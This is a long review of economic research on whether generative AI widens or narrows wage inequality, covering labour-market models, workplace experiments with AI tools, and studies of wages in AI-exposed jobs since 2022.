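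Models differ in how strongly they predict AI will reduce inequality, and much of the difference comes from whether AI makes tasks easier in them. Althoff and Reichardt find a small rise in inequality when they remove this effect. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, inequality would fall if easier entry were the only effect. Even without tasks becoming easier, Freund and Mann find a small fall in inequality because of which tasks they expect AI to take over.

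Different demand elasticities can probably explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger disagree with Althoff and Reichardt. Simplification can't, since both models include it. Hosseini and Lichtinger use an elasticity of 5, which turns the large time savings in well-paid work into large pay rises. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, based on estimates from earlier technology, and Carpena and Galle use 1.34, so in their models customers get most of the benefit.

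The models also differ on how scarce top earners are. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that a person below an occupation's expertise requirement can't do the job at all, and hardly anyone is close to qualifying for the best-paid work. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, a person three steps short in one skill can do the task at two thirds of a qualified person's productivity, so simplifying the task slightly lets many more people compete for it. Surgeons are probably closer to the first description and financial analysts to the second.

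Althoff and Reichardt's model also has too few very high earners. The top 1 percent receive 2 percent of wages in the model, compared with 5 percent in the NLSY79. The model's estimate of almost no gain at the 99th percentile is therefore among the least reliable results in the table, though a gain that small is more believable for the well-paid professionals below that percentile.

Movement between jobs has its largest effect on how soon these changes happen. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, apart from the effect of lacking the skills, a shop assistant faces the same fixed cost to become a cook as to become a lawyer. If the model included licensing barriers, professionals would keep more of the gains from time savings, and pay at the top would be closer to Hosseini and Lichtinger's prediction.

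All four models predict some benefit for low earners, but most of it goes to people who do physical work. Mechanics gain most in Carpena and Galle's model, and skilled manual workers are over-represented among the winners in Freund and Mann's. Low-paid cognitive workers do much worse. Administrative services has nearly the smallest pay growth of the nine occupations, specialists in processing records lose, and the total wages of office staff shrink. These results probably understate the losses of clerks who can't find new work, because Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment and the employment rate rises in Carpena and Galle's.

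## Inside one occupation, does AI help the weaker or the stronger workers?

Economy-wide models have to assume how much AI helps each person in an occupation. Experiments can measure it by giving an AI tool to some workers and comparing them with others who do the same job without it. These experiments rank workers within an occupation or firm, and nearly all measure what workers produce, but very few measure what they earn.

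### Weaker workers catch up

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave two writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. The tasks were typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone wrote the first piece unaided, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. Other professionals graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

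ChatGPT cut the average time on the task from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised grades by 18 percent. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points and saved about 10 minutes, while those who had done well saved the time but kept the same grades. A person's first grade also predicted the second less well with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.41.

Most participants submitted ChatGPT's work. A third said they hadn't edited it at all, and those who did spent about three minutes on it. Graders scored the participants' versions no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The gap between strong and weak writers therefore closed largely because both groups submitted ChatGPT's writing, and the experiment doesn't show that the weak writers got better. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they required no knowledge of a particular company. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees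 Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a later writing experiment at a fintech firm, in which AI made novices faster but didn't eliminate their gap with the experts.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best evidence from an ordinary workplace. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an AI assistant that suggests replies during chats. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them. Problems resolved per hour rose by 15 percent overall, by about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents, and by 36 percent among the lowest fifth by past performance. The top fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

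Managers decided who got the assistant first and might have favoured promising agents, but the results held up when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only the date on which an agent's whole company, office or team first received it. Some of the improvement also seems to come from learning, because agents who had used the assistant for three months still handled chats faster during software crashes than they had before it arrived. Crashes were rare, though, and the estimate is noisy. Agents who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 resolutions an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

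Weaker consultants also gained more from AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group, which is also the source of Carpena and Galle's 25 percent time saving. With GPT-4, the performance of below-average consultants improved by 43 percent and that of above-average ones by 17 percent. But on a task that looked about as hard and lay just beyond what GPT-4 could do, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

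Firms screen the people they hire, so workers within a firm differ less than people in the general population. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 1,174 adults from outside any firm and ranked them by education, so that the comparison covers the wider workforce. On a general business problem, the better educated outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Differences in education still showed when people worked without AI.

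### Stronger workers pull ahead

Small business owners have much more to decide for themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stands and internet cafés. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard training guide, which people rarely use.

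The AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that the adviser reduced performance by nearly 10 percent among business owners who had been below the median beforehand, and may have raised performance by over 15 percent among those above it. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so they didn't find the pattern by searching through the data. The gain for the stronger owners is less certain than the difference between the groups.

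Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners tended to act on the generic parts, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can easily cost more than it brings in. The stronger owners picked out ideas that fitted their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Profit is an owner's income, so this study comes closer to measuring pay than most of the others. It is less useful for predicting effects on employees, because a manager would often stop a bad price cut.

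People with more expertise also seem to get more out of programming agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Novices' sessions met a strict standard of verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for everyone else. When they ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for others.

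In this analysis, an expert is someone who understands the problem. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules the software must apply counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking about an unfamiliar language does not. People in most occupations did almost as well as software engineers.

The analysis has no comparison group without AI. Novices would surely fail more often than experts without Claude too, perhaps by a wider margin, since many of them couldn't write a program at all. Anthropic also judged expertise from the sessions themselves, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly may make its user look less expert. The results are good evidence that knowledge still matters when an agent writes the code, but weak evidence that agents have widened the gap between novices and experts.

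AI can also fail to help experts on work they know very well. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial had no novices, and the tools are long out of date. METR has struggled to repeat it because too many developers now refuse to work without AI.

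A well-known paper on materials scientists reported that AI helped the best of them far more than the rest, but MIT has since said it has no confidence in the research, according to Charter, a publication about work.

### Economists with and without assistants

In October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* that AI seemed to be narrowing the support gap among economists and widening the seniority gap. The article covers *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, by Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang. It is Jiang's job-market paper, which a new economist presents when applying for academic posts.

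Jiang and Wang used publication records from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, signs of AI-assisted writing in papers, and a survey of 227 academic economists. After ChatGPT's release, economists without research assistants placed a larger share of their papers in leading journals. Where exposure to AI was greater, the output gap between economists with and without assistants was smaller, but the gap between senior and junior researchers was larger. The evidence that AI raised output on average was weak.

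These two results are consistent if AI makes up for lacking an assistant better than it makes up for lacking experience. Assistants clean data and write code, and AI can now do much of that for anyone. Junior economists have less sense of which questions are worth asking, and AI helps less with that. This is close to the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Juniors in the study used AI more than seniors did, so the gap between them probably widened because seniors gained more from using it. In Jiang and Wang's model, the gaps can narrow at first and then widen as AI gets better at conceptual work.

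Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) reached a different conclusion about juniors. They compared social and behavioural scientists who adopted generative AI with similar ones who didn't, and found that adopters published more papers. They write in ProMarket (2026) that the gains are particularly clear among early-career researchers. But researchers choose whether to adopt AI, and ambitious young scholars who do might have published more anyway. Matching adopters to similar non-adopters corrects for this only as far as the data record ambition. It is still unclear whether AI has favoured junior or senior researchers.

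Research assistants are junior cognitive workers too, so a professor who catches up because AI has replaced the need for one does so partly at their expense. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, found that the share of NBER papers thanking an assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after. The drop is small, and the share depends on habits of thanking people as well as on hiring. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that, among papers by the same economist, those that disclose AI use credit more assistants than the others, perhaps because bigger projects use more of every kind of help.

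### What separates the two groups of results

Rembrand Koning, who worked on the Kenyan experiment, told Charter that it matters whether AI produces a job's output or an input to it. A support agent can send the suggested reply and a marketer can submit the press release, but a business owner who receives 20 suggestions still has to choose one and make it work. Weaker workers gain most when AI produces the output, because it supplies the skill they lack. When AI produces an input, they lack the skill to judge its suggestions, and a poor choice can leave them worse off than if they had received no advice.

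The amount of freedom in a job has a similar effect. Ben Weidmann of the Harvard Skills Lab suggests measuring this freedom by how many different paths a worker could take in a day and how much their outcomes differ. Support agents have few paths and soon hear from customers if an answer was wrong, while business owners have many and may wait months to learn that a price cut was a mistake.

The effect also depends on whether AI can do the task, as the consultants' results show, and what AI can do changes from year to year. A better AI adviser could ask a Kenyan owner about margins before recommending a price cut, so she would need less judgment of her own. Agents instead favor stronger workers, as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts, because they take over the writing and leave people to plan and check, where experts have the advantage. The direct evidence on agents is thin. Even Anthropic's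 analysis covers only sessions in which a person was interacting with Claude, so it leaves out agents that run unattended.

### Why higher productivity may not mean higher pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages, and their results are compatible with very different outcomes for pay. The lowest fifth of agents went from resolving about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9, a 36 percent rise. Suppose a hypothetical top agent resolves 3 an hour with or without AI, and competition makes pay equal to the number of problems resolved times the price per problem.

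| | Price per problem | Novice's hourly pay | Top agent's hourly pay | Top agent's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10.00 | $14.00 | $30.00 | 114% |
| With AI, price unchanged | $10.00 | $19.00 | $30.00 | 58% |
| With AI, price falls by a quarter | $7.37 | $14.00 | $22.10 | 58% |
| AI can also resolve problems alone for $5 | $5.00 | $9.50 | $15.00 | 58% |

The top agent's premium falls by half in all three cases with AI, so a productivity experiment would give the same result in each. But novices gain in one case, experts lose in another, and both lose heavily in the last. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand and on whether the firm still needs a person to answer.

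The example also counts all resolved problems equally. If top agents handle problems that novices can't, they keep more of their premium. They may still lose some of it, because the company uses their conversations to train the assistant that helps other agents catch up.

If novices match experts because AI does the work, they may also be easier to replace. An employer may wonder what a marketer adds if ChatGPT's unedited press release gets the same grade as the version the marketer hands in. Noy and Zhang ask whether an advertising firm will want ten juniors editing ChatGPT's drafts or one senior manager directing it. In a later experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI matched two-person teams without it. A firm could respond by giving its teams AI to improve their work, or by replacing each two-person team with one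 person using AI.

An experiment that gives each worker a tool can't show whether a firm would decide it needs fewer workers. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that this missing effect probably influences inequality the most. Someone who never gets hired has no productivity to measure, so even a large, equalising gain among those who stay is weak evidence about the whole occupation.

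Individual gains can also shrink before they reach a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers and found that autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180 percent. The gains in finished software were far smaller, partly because people still had to do other steps. The gains that remain may go to owners rather than workers. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, points out that pay could become more equal among workers while total income becomes less equal, if a larger share of income goes to the owners of AI and other capital.

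### Where researchers could see earnings

Clients hire online freelancers one job at a time, so demand can change within months, and the platform records what each person earns. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to freelancers in less affected fields, those offering writing services that ChatGPT could do got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent, which suggests they also earned about 3 percent less per job. Freelancers in image-related work had similar losses after the release of image generators.

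Freelancers with good past performance lost about as much work as others, and there are signs that the top ones lost more. One would expect this if AI brings weak writers up to a good standard, because clients then have less reason to pay extra for a good writer. Business owners in Kenya showed the opposite pattern. The evidence on freelancers covers only one platform in the first months of ChatGPT. Freelance contracts are also short, so a salaried writer's pay would probably respond more slowly.

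*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studied Pixiv, a website where people share manga-style artwork, after an image generator launched in October 2022. Creators, including professional and highly productive ones, posted less, and their work got less attention from viewers. The study measures attention, which matters to artists who find paying customers through the site, but not income.

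Earlier technologies also hurt some of the best-paid people in an occupation. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to find which workers new inventions affected, then followed those workers' earnings in US administrative records. Inventions that replaced labour reduced earnings growth for workers of every kind, while those that helped people do their tasks reduced it mainly for older and highly paid workers, even though employment and total wages in the occupation rose.

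Their explanation is that skill is partly tied to a particular generation of technology. Someone who has spent 20 years mastering one way of working loses her lead when a better way arrives, and newcomers learn the new way from the start. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggested something similar for late-career workers in jobs exposed to AI. If AI follows this pattern, an occupation's total wages could grow while its most accomplished workers earn less than they otherwise would have, and occupation-wide figures would show only the growth.

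## What has happened to wages in exposed jobs since 2022?

Since 2022, US pay in jobs highly exposed to AI has fallen behind pay in less exposed jobs. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) estimates that the median hourly wage in highly exposed jobs had fallen 4.9 percent by 2025, relative to jobs with little exposure. Starting wages had fallen 10.8 percent by 2026. Junior workers lost the most, while senior workers lost little or nothing. Economists disagree about how much of the relative decline AI caused, and a study of Danish workers found no change in pay.

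### How the comparison works

Programmers' pay might fall because of AI or because the whole economy has slowed. Azar and his co-authors separate the two with difference-in-differences, which compares how pay changed in more and less exposed jobs over the same period. Suppose that, after inflation, programmers at insurance companies earned 3 percent less in 2025 than in 2022, while security guards at the same companies earned 2 percent more. The estimated effect is the difference, about 5 percent. It measures AI's effect only if both groups' pay would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Nobody can observe that, but pay in more and less exposed jobs moved roughly in parallel from 2018 to 2022.

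Exposure is a matter of degree, so the calculation uses the Eloundou scores, which run from 0 to 1:

log wage = a + b + β · (exposure × after 2022) + θ · (remote work × after 2022)

a is the usual pay of an occupation in its industry, and b is the effect of anything that affects a whole industry in a given year, such as a bad year for banks. θ allows for a separate pay trend in jobs suited to remote work. β is the change in pay associated with exposure.

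The 2025 estimate, a β of −0.083, means that pay fell about 8 percent more in a fully exposed job than in one with no exposure. Few jobs are at either extreme, so Azar and his co-authors compare the 10th percentile of exposure with the 90th. These percentiles rank jobs by exposure, not by wage. Cleaners are near the bottom, while programmers and office clerks are both near the top, although programmers earn far more. The two percentiles are about 0.6 apart on the exposure scale, so a β of −0.083 implies the 4.9 percent fall.

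The study covers six groups of industries that employ many cognitive workers, including finance, information and professional services. Its wage figures come from two sources. A US government survey gives the median hourly wage of each occupation in each industry up to 2025. Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and professional profiles, provides data up to June 2026 on 1.7 million groups of workers who share an employer, an occupation and a metropolitan area. With Revelio's data, Azar and his co-authors can compare a firm's programmers with its receptionists in the same year. They look at starting wages, which usually change faster than the pay of existing staff.

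### Juniors lost most

The table converts their yearly estimates to a common comparison between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Change since 2022, relative to less exposed jobs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, government survey | −2.2%* | −6.7% | −4.9% | no data |
| Starting wages, all positions | −3.9% | −4.1% | −7.7% | −10.8% |
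| Starting wages, junior positions | −2.4% | −3.4% | −5.4% | −7.5% |
| Starting wages, mid-level positions | −2.5% | −1.7% | −1.5% | −3.2% |
| Starting wages, senior positions | −2.9% | −1.7%* | −1.3%* | −1.8%* |

In 2023, exposed workers at all three levels lost about the same. The levels separated afterwards, as juniors' losses tripled and seniors' shrank.

The 10.8 percent fall for all positions in 2026 is larger than the fall at any single level. If the mix of levels had stayed the same, it would lie between the smallest and largest of those falls, so part of it must come from something else, such as more hiring at lower levels or differences between the samples. The figures for each level are a better guide to what happened to a given kind of job.

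Junior here means low in the firm's hierarchy, and many junior workers are not young. Starting wages for junior workers fell in every age group, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. Among mid-level workers, starting wages clearly fell only for those under 40. This fits the earlier argument about tacit knowledge, since a 50-year-old who is still in a junior position probably works in a job where experience adds little.

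IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), an article from the business school where Azar and Giné work, attributes the pattern to the drafting, summarising and basic analysis that junior jobs involve.

The losses are largest in information, smaller in finance and professional services, and absent in administrative services, which includes many low-paid workers. The absence of losses there fits poorly with the economy-wide models, in which office staff do badly. But the study does not report results by occupation, so clerks in other industries may still have had losses.

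People who list AI skills on their profiles have starting wages about 9 percent higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city. But starting wages fall in groups where more people list such skills. A skill can raise one person's pay relative to her colleagues' while the going rate for the job declines. For example, an accountant can lose her advantage once every accountant has the same tool.

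### Have employers gained power over wages?

An employer can pay less when its workers have no better job to go to. In highly exposed jobs, the share of workers who leave each year fell by 3.0 percentage points relative to less exposed jobs, or almost a fifth of its earlier level. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer workers moving straight to another job. The share who left and stayed out of work hardly changed.

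Azar and his co-authors then measured how much departures fall when a firm pays 1 percent more. Firms may raise pay because people are leaving, so to avoid confusing cause and effect, the researchers predicted a firm's pay in each occupation from how generously it pays in others. Before ChatGPT, paying 1 percent more reduced departures by 5.2 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 1.9 percent in the least exposed fifth. Afterwards, the reductions were 2.9 percent and 1.4 percent.

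A standard model of wage-setting turns these responses into pay:

wage = value of the worker's output / (1 + 1/(2r))

where r is the response. If workers leave readily, r is large and the wage is close to what they produce. The table applies the formula to someone who produces $50 an hour.

| Exposure of the job | Response before → after | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
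| Least exposed fifth | 1.87 → 1.36 | $39.47 | $36.53 | −7% |
| Middle fifth | 2.29 → 1.44 | $41.03 | $37.10 | −10% |
| Most exposed fifth | 5.16 → 2.95 | $45.58 | $42.75 | −6% |

Azar and his co-authors emphasise that the gap between output and pay grew by 75 percent for the most exposed workers and by 38 percent for the least exposed. But the most exposed workers started with a small gap. The formula implies pay losses for every group, with slightly smaller losses for the most exposed fifth than for the others. Employers' growing power alone therefore can't explain why exposed jobs fell behind. Lower demand for the work is a more likely reason, and it would also reduce the number of outside offers.

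Azar and his co-authors present the formula as an illustration because it ignores bargaining, benefits and firms' internal pay rules. The weaker response in every fifth suggests that much of the change came from a cooler job market, which has little to do with AI.

### How firm the figures are

Revelio lacks data on what most people earn, so it estimates starting wages with a statistical model that uses the firm, job title, location, seniority and tenure. It bases these estimates on job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. If advertisements for analysts offer less, the model may lower its estimate for every new analyst, including one who negotiated higher pay.

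As a check, Azar et al. used only the wages that employers advertised. These fell 8.7 percent by 2026 over the same range of exposure, so the fall did not come from the model. However, advertised wages are offers, not what people end up earning.

The government survey collects data on actual pay from employers, but the size of its result depends on how jobs are weighted. The main estimate implies an average wage fall of 4.6 percent over 2023 to 2025. It gives extra weight to jobs with an unusual level of exposure for their type, to make exposed and less exposed jobs more comparable. Without this weighting, the fall is about 1.3 percent. With a different version of it, the fall is about 6.8 percent, though that estimate is only borderline significant. All three estimates are negative, but they vary too much to show whether the effect is small or substantial.

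Azar and his co-authors also report no detectable change in employment, and conclude that AI has affected wages before jobs. The survey is weak evidence for that order because its employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large loss of jobs. The central estimate is a fall of about 11 percent, with an uncertainty range from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about 10 percent.

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), the first version of the study, ranked firms by how exposed their workforce was to AI. Average wages at exposed firms fell 4.5 percent relative to unexposed ones. Starting wages there fell 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level workers. In the later version, which ranks jobs instead of firms, the mid-level loss is much smaller than the junior loss. The result for juniors has held up better than the result for mid-level workers,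 but the two versions share authors and much of their data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### The college wage premium

Exposed jobs employ a disproportionate share of graduates, so a fall in pay in those jobs should reduce the college wage premium, the gap in pay between people with and without a degree. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín measured this premium in another paper, using a US household survey. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. These are differences in log wages, meaning graduates earned about 87 percent more than non-graduates in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026.

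By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with 0.086 lower log wages. This is close to the government survey's 0.083 for 2025, although the household survey collects its wage data separately. The paper's figures imply that graduates' jobs are about 0.17 more exposed than other workers' jobs on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying 0.086 by 0.17 gives a fall in the graduate wage premium of about 0.014, or 28 percent of the total fall of 0.051.

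The other 72 percent has some other cause, and Azar and his co-authors call even the 28 percent "noncausal". The blogger does not think AI is driving the change. The college wage premium doubled from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000, then stalled long before ChatGPT, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) attributes the stagnation mainly to technology, which was no longer raising the demand for graduates as quickly.

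Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer one explanation for the slowdown. New technologies require skilled workers at first, but fewer as the technologies age. The pace of invention rose from the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s, so more of the technology in use is now old. In their model, the premium begins to fall in the 2010s even without generative AI. But that process is slow, and a drop of 0.051 in four years is sudden. Azar et al. find that this drop implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in data going back to 1914.

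The pay gap between graduates and other workers can shrink while the gap between senior and junior staff grows. In the invented example below, exposure to AI cuts pay by 7.5 percent for juniors and 1.8 percent for seniors, as Azar and his co-authors estimate for 2026. Half of the graduates are junior and half are senior. The worker without a degree has a job that AI does not affect.

| | Before | After |
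|---|---|---|
| Worker without a degree | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Junior graduate | $60,000 | $55,500 |
| Senior graduate | $120,000 | $117,840 |
| Average graduate's lead over the worker without a degree | 88% | 81% |
| Senior's lead over the junior | 100% | 112% |

Researchers would correctly find that AI reduced inequality if they ranked people by education, but increased it if they ranked people within the firm, as with the junior programmer in the earlier example.

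The example assumes that the firm employs as many juniors as before. If it hires fewer, average graduate pay rises because a larger share of the remaining graduates are senior, and the measured premium understates the loss. If the worker without a degree is a clerk in a highly exposed job, the premium might not fall at all.

### Studies that find smaller effects or none

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours, and compared people who adopted chatbots with similar people who did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

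The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, according to a summary by RFBerlin. Among chatbot users, 98 percent said the tools had not affected their earnings. The result held even for daily users and those who saved more than an hour on each day of use. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT, so the difference would have looked like an effect of AI if the two groups had been compared only at a single date.

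The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different groups of workers. Suppose AI makes accounting cheaper and the going rate for accountants falls 5 percent. Accountants who use chatbots and accountants who don't would both lose 5 percent, so comparing them would show no effect. Azar and his co-authors would find the loss because they compare accountants with people in less exposed jobs.

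Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that promoted chatbots with workplaces that did not, and again found no difference in wages. This makes it less likely that AI lets individual firms cut pay, but it is weak evidence against a fall in pay across a whole profession. Their data also end in December 2024, before the gap in American starting wages widened from 4 percent.

Danish chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or clerical work. The earnings of the small group who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. People who change jobs by choice usually get a raise, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

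In the United States, Davis found no overall relationship between exposure and wage growth across the occupations he compared. Average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen 16.7 percent since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide, while employment in that industry fell 5 percent. Some of that pay rise may reflect firms employing fewer juniors, which raises the average even if no one's pay changes.

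Davis's overall result does not show the split described earlier between occupations with low and high experience premiums. In an occupation with the typical experience premium of 40 percent, exposure made no clear difference to wages. In jobs with no experience premium, the estimated loss is modest, at roughly 2 percent over three years and a similar range of exposure. Davis compares occupations, while the result for juniors compares positions within firms, but both suggest that AI lowers pay where a job requires little experience.

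Other American studies tend to find small gains. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that total wages and employment rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaces workers directly. Total wages can rise because a sector employs more people, even if each earns no more than before.

A July 2026 paper from the investment firm Apollo found wage losses in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution and none at the top. Its measure of exposure relies on usage data from a single AI company, and the paper has not been through academic review.

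*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger wage losses than any American study. It uses 5 million job advertisements and ranks Beijing's neighbourhoods by how exposed their jobs were in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell about 13 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, but highly exposed neighbourhoods kept attracting educated workers. He, Zhao and colleagues think that AI made skilled tasks easier and that more people were competing for the demanding work that remained. This resembles what Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when more people can do a job.

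There are reasons to doubt the size of the Beijing effect. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies. The result holds after He and colleagues adjust for this, the pandemic and the property slump, but the estimate for 2024 is only about half that for 2023 and no longer clearly different from zero. A ranking of neighbourhoods also can't show whether high or low earners lost, because a district full of software companies employs receptionists too.

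### Interest rates, remote work and earlier trends

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the weak market for exposed jobs. The US Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in 40 years in March 2022. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38 percent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell further in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

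Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check the dates they cite. They also point out that in late 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Their own evidence is about hiring, but they note that the best-known study of young workers' payroll records found little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed jobs.

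M. R. Frank and four co-authors reach a similar view of the timing in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used US unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. Exposed groups normally have a much lower risk, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and its size followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for interest rates.

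Other changes in 2022 also affected jobs exposed to AI. Technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a change in US tax law made firms spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once.

Their evidence on pay, however, resembles that of Azar and his co-authors. Graduates whose first job was in a more exposed occupation used to earn more than their peers, and about 70 percent of that advantage disappeared after ChatGPT's release. Both studies rely on Revelio's estimated salaries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

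Yearly wage data cannot separate the effect of the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022, from the effect of ChatGPT, which was released that November. Pay responds slowly, so both effects would show up in 2023, and the parallel trends before 2022 therefore don't rule out interest rates as the cause. But if interest rates were the main cause, the gap in starting wages should have started to close after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. Instead, the gap nearly doubled in 2025 and widened again in 2026.

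The results by seniority suggest a mixture of causes. Losses were equal at every level in 2023, when few firms had adopted AI, which looks like a general slump in office work. Juniors then kept losing while seniors recovered, which looks more like AI taking over junior tasks. This pattern isn't conclusive, because a weak job market also tends to hurt newcomers for longest.

Azar and his co-authors try to remove the effect of interest rates by comparing jobs within the same firm and year, since a rise in borrowing costs affects the whole firm. But a bank short of money might still cut analysts' pay more than receptionists', so their strictest test compares people in the same occupation. O\*NET divides some occupations into finer ones, whose exposure scores can differ. Financial managers, for example, include both treasurers and investment fund managers. A firm would count as more exposed if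 its financial managers were mostly in the more exposed kind of work before ChatGPT.

Starting wages still fell with exposure in this test, and more steeply than in the main estimate. The test rules out any explanation that applies to a whole occupation in a given year. But most occupations have no finer divisions, so the result depends on a narrow set of jobs and on how accurately Revelio assigns people to them.

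Remote work is harder to separate from AI because the two affect largely the same jobs, as the British data showed. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. They used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries to estimate how each factor affected juniors' share of jobs. Analyzed separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared.

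Lambert and Schindler studied who gets hired, and their result may not carry over to pay. Remote work could lower wages in exposed jobs because many people accept less money to work from home. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8 percent of pay for the option. But when Azar and his co-authors include remote work in their calculation, the link between AI exposure and wages barely changes. Remote work is associated with lower wages in the government survey and higher wages in Revelio's data, so it has no consistent effect on pay that could explain the losses.

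The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be linked. Forked Lightning's newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. A manager who explains a task in writing instead of in person has already written most of a prompt. If the article is right, controlling for remote work may also remove some of the effect of AI.

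## What does the wage distribution hide when firms hire fewer juniors?

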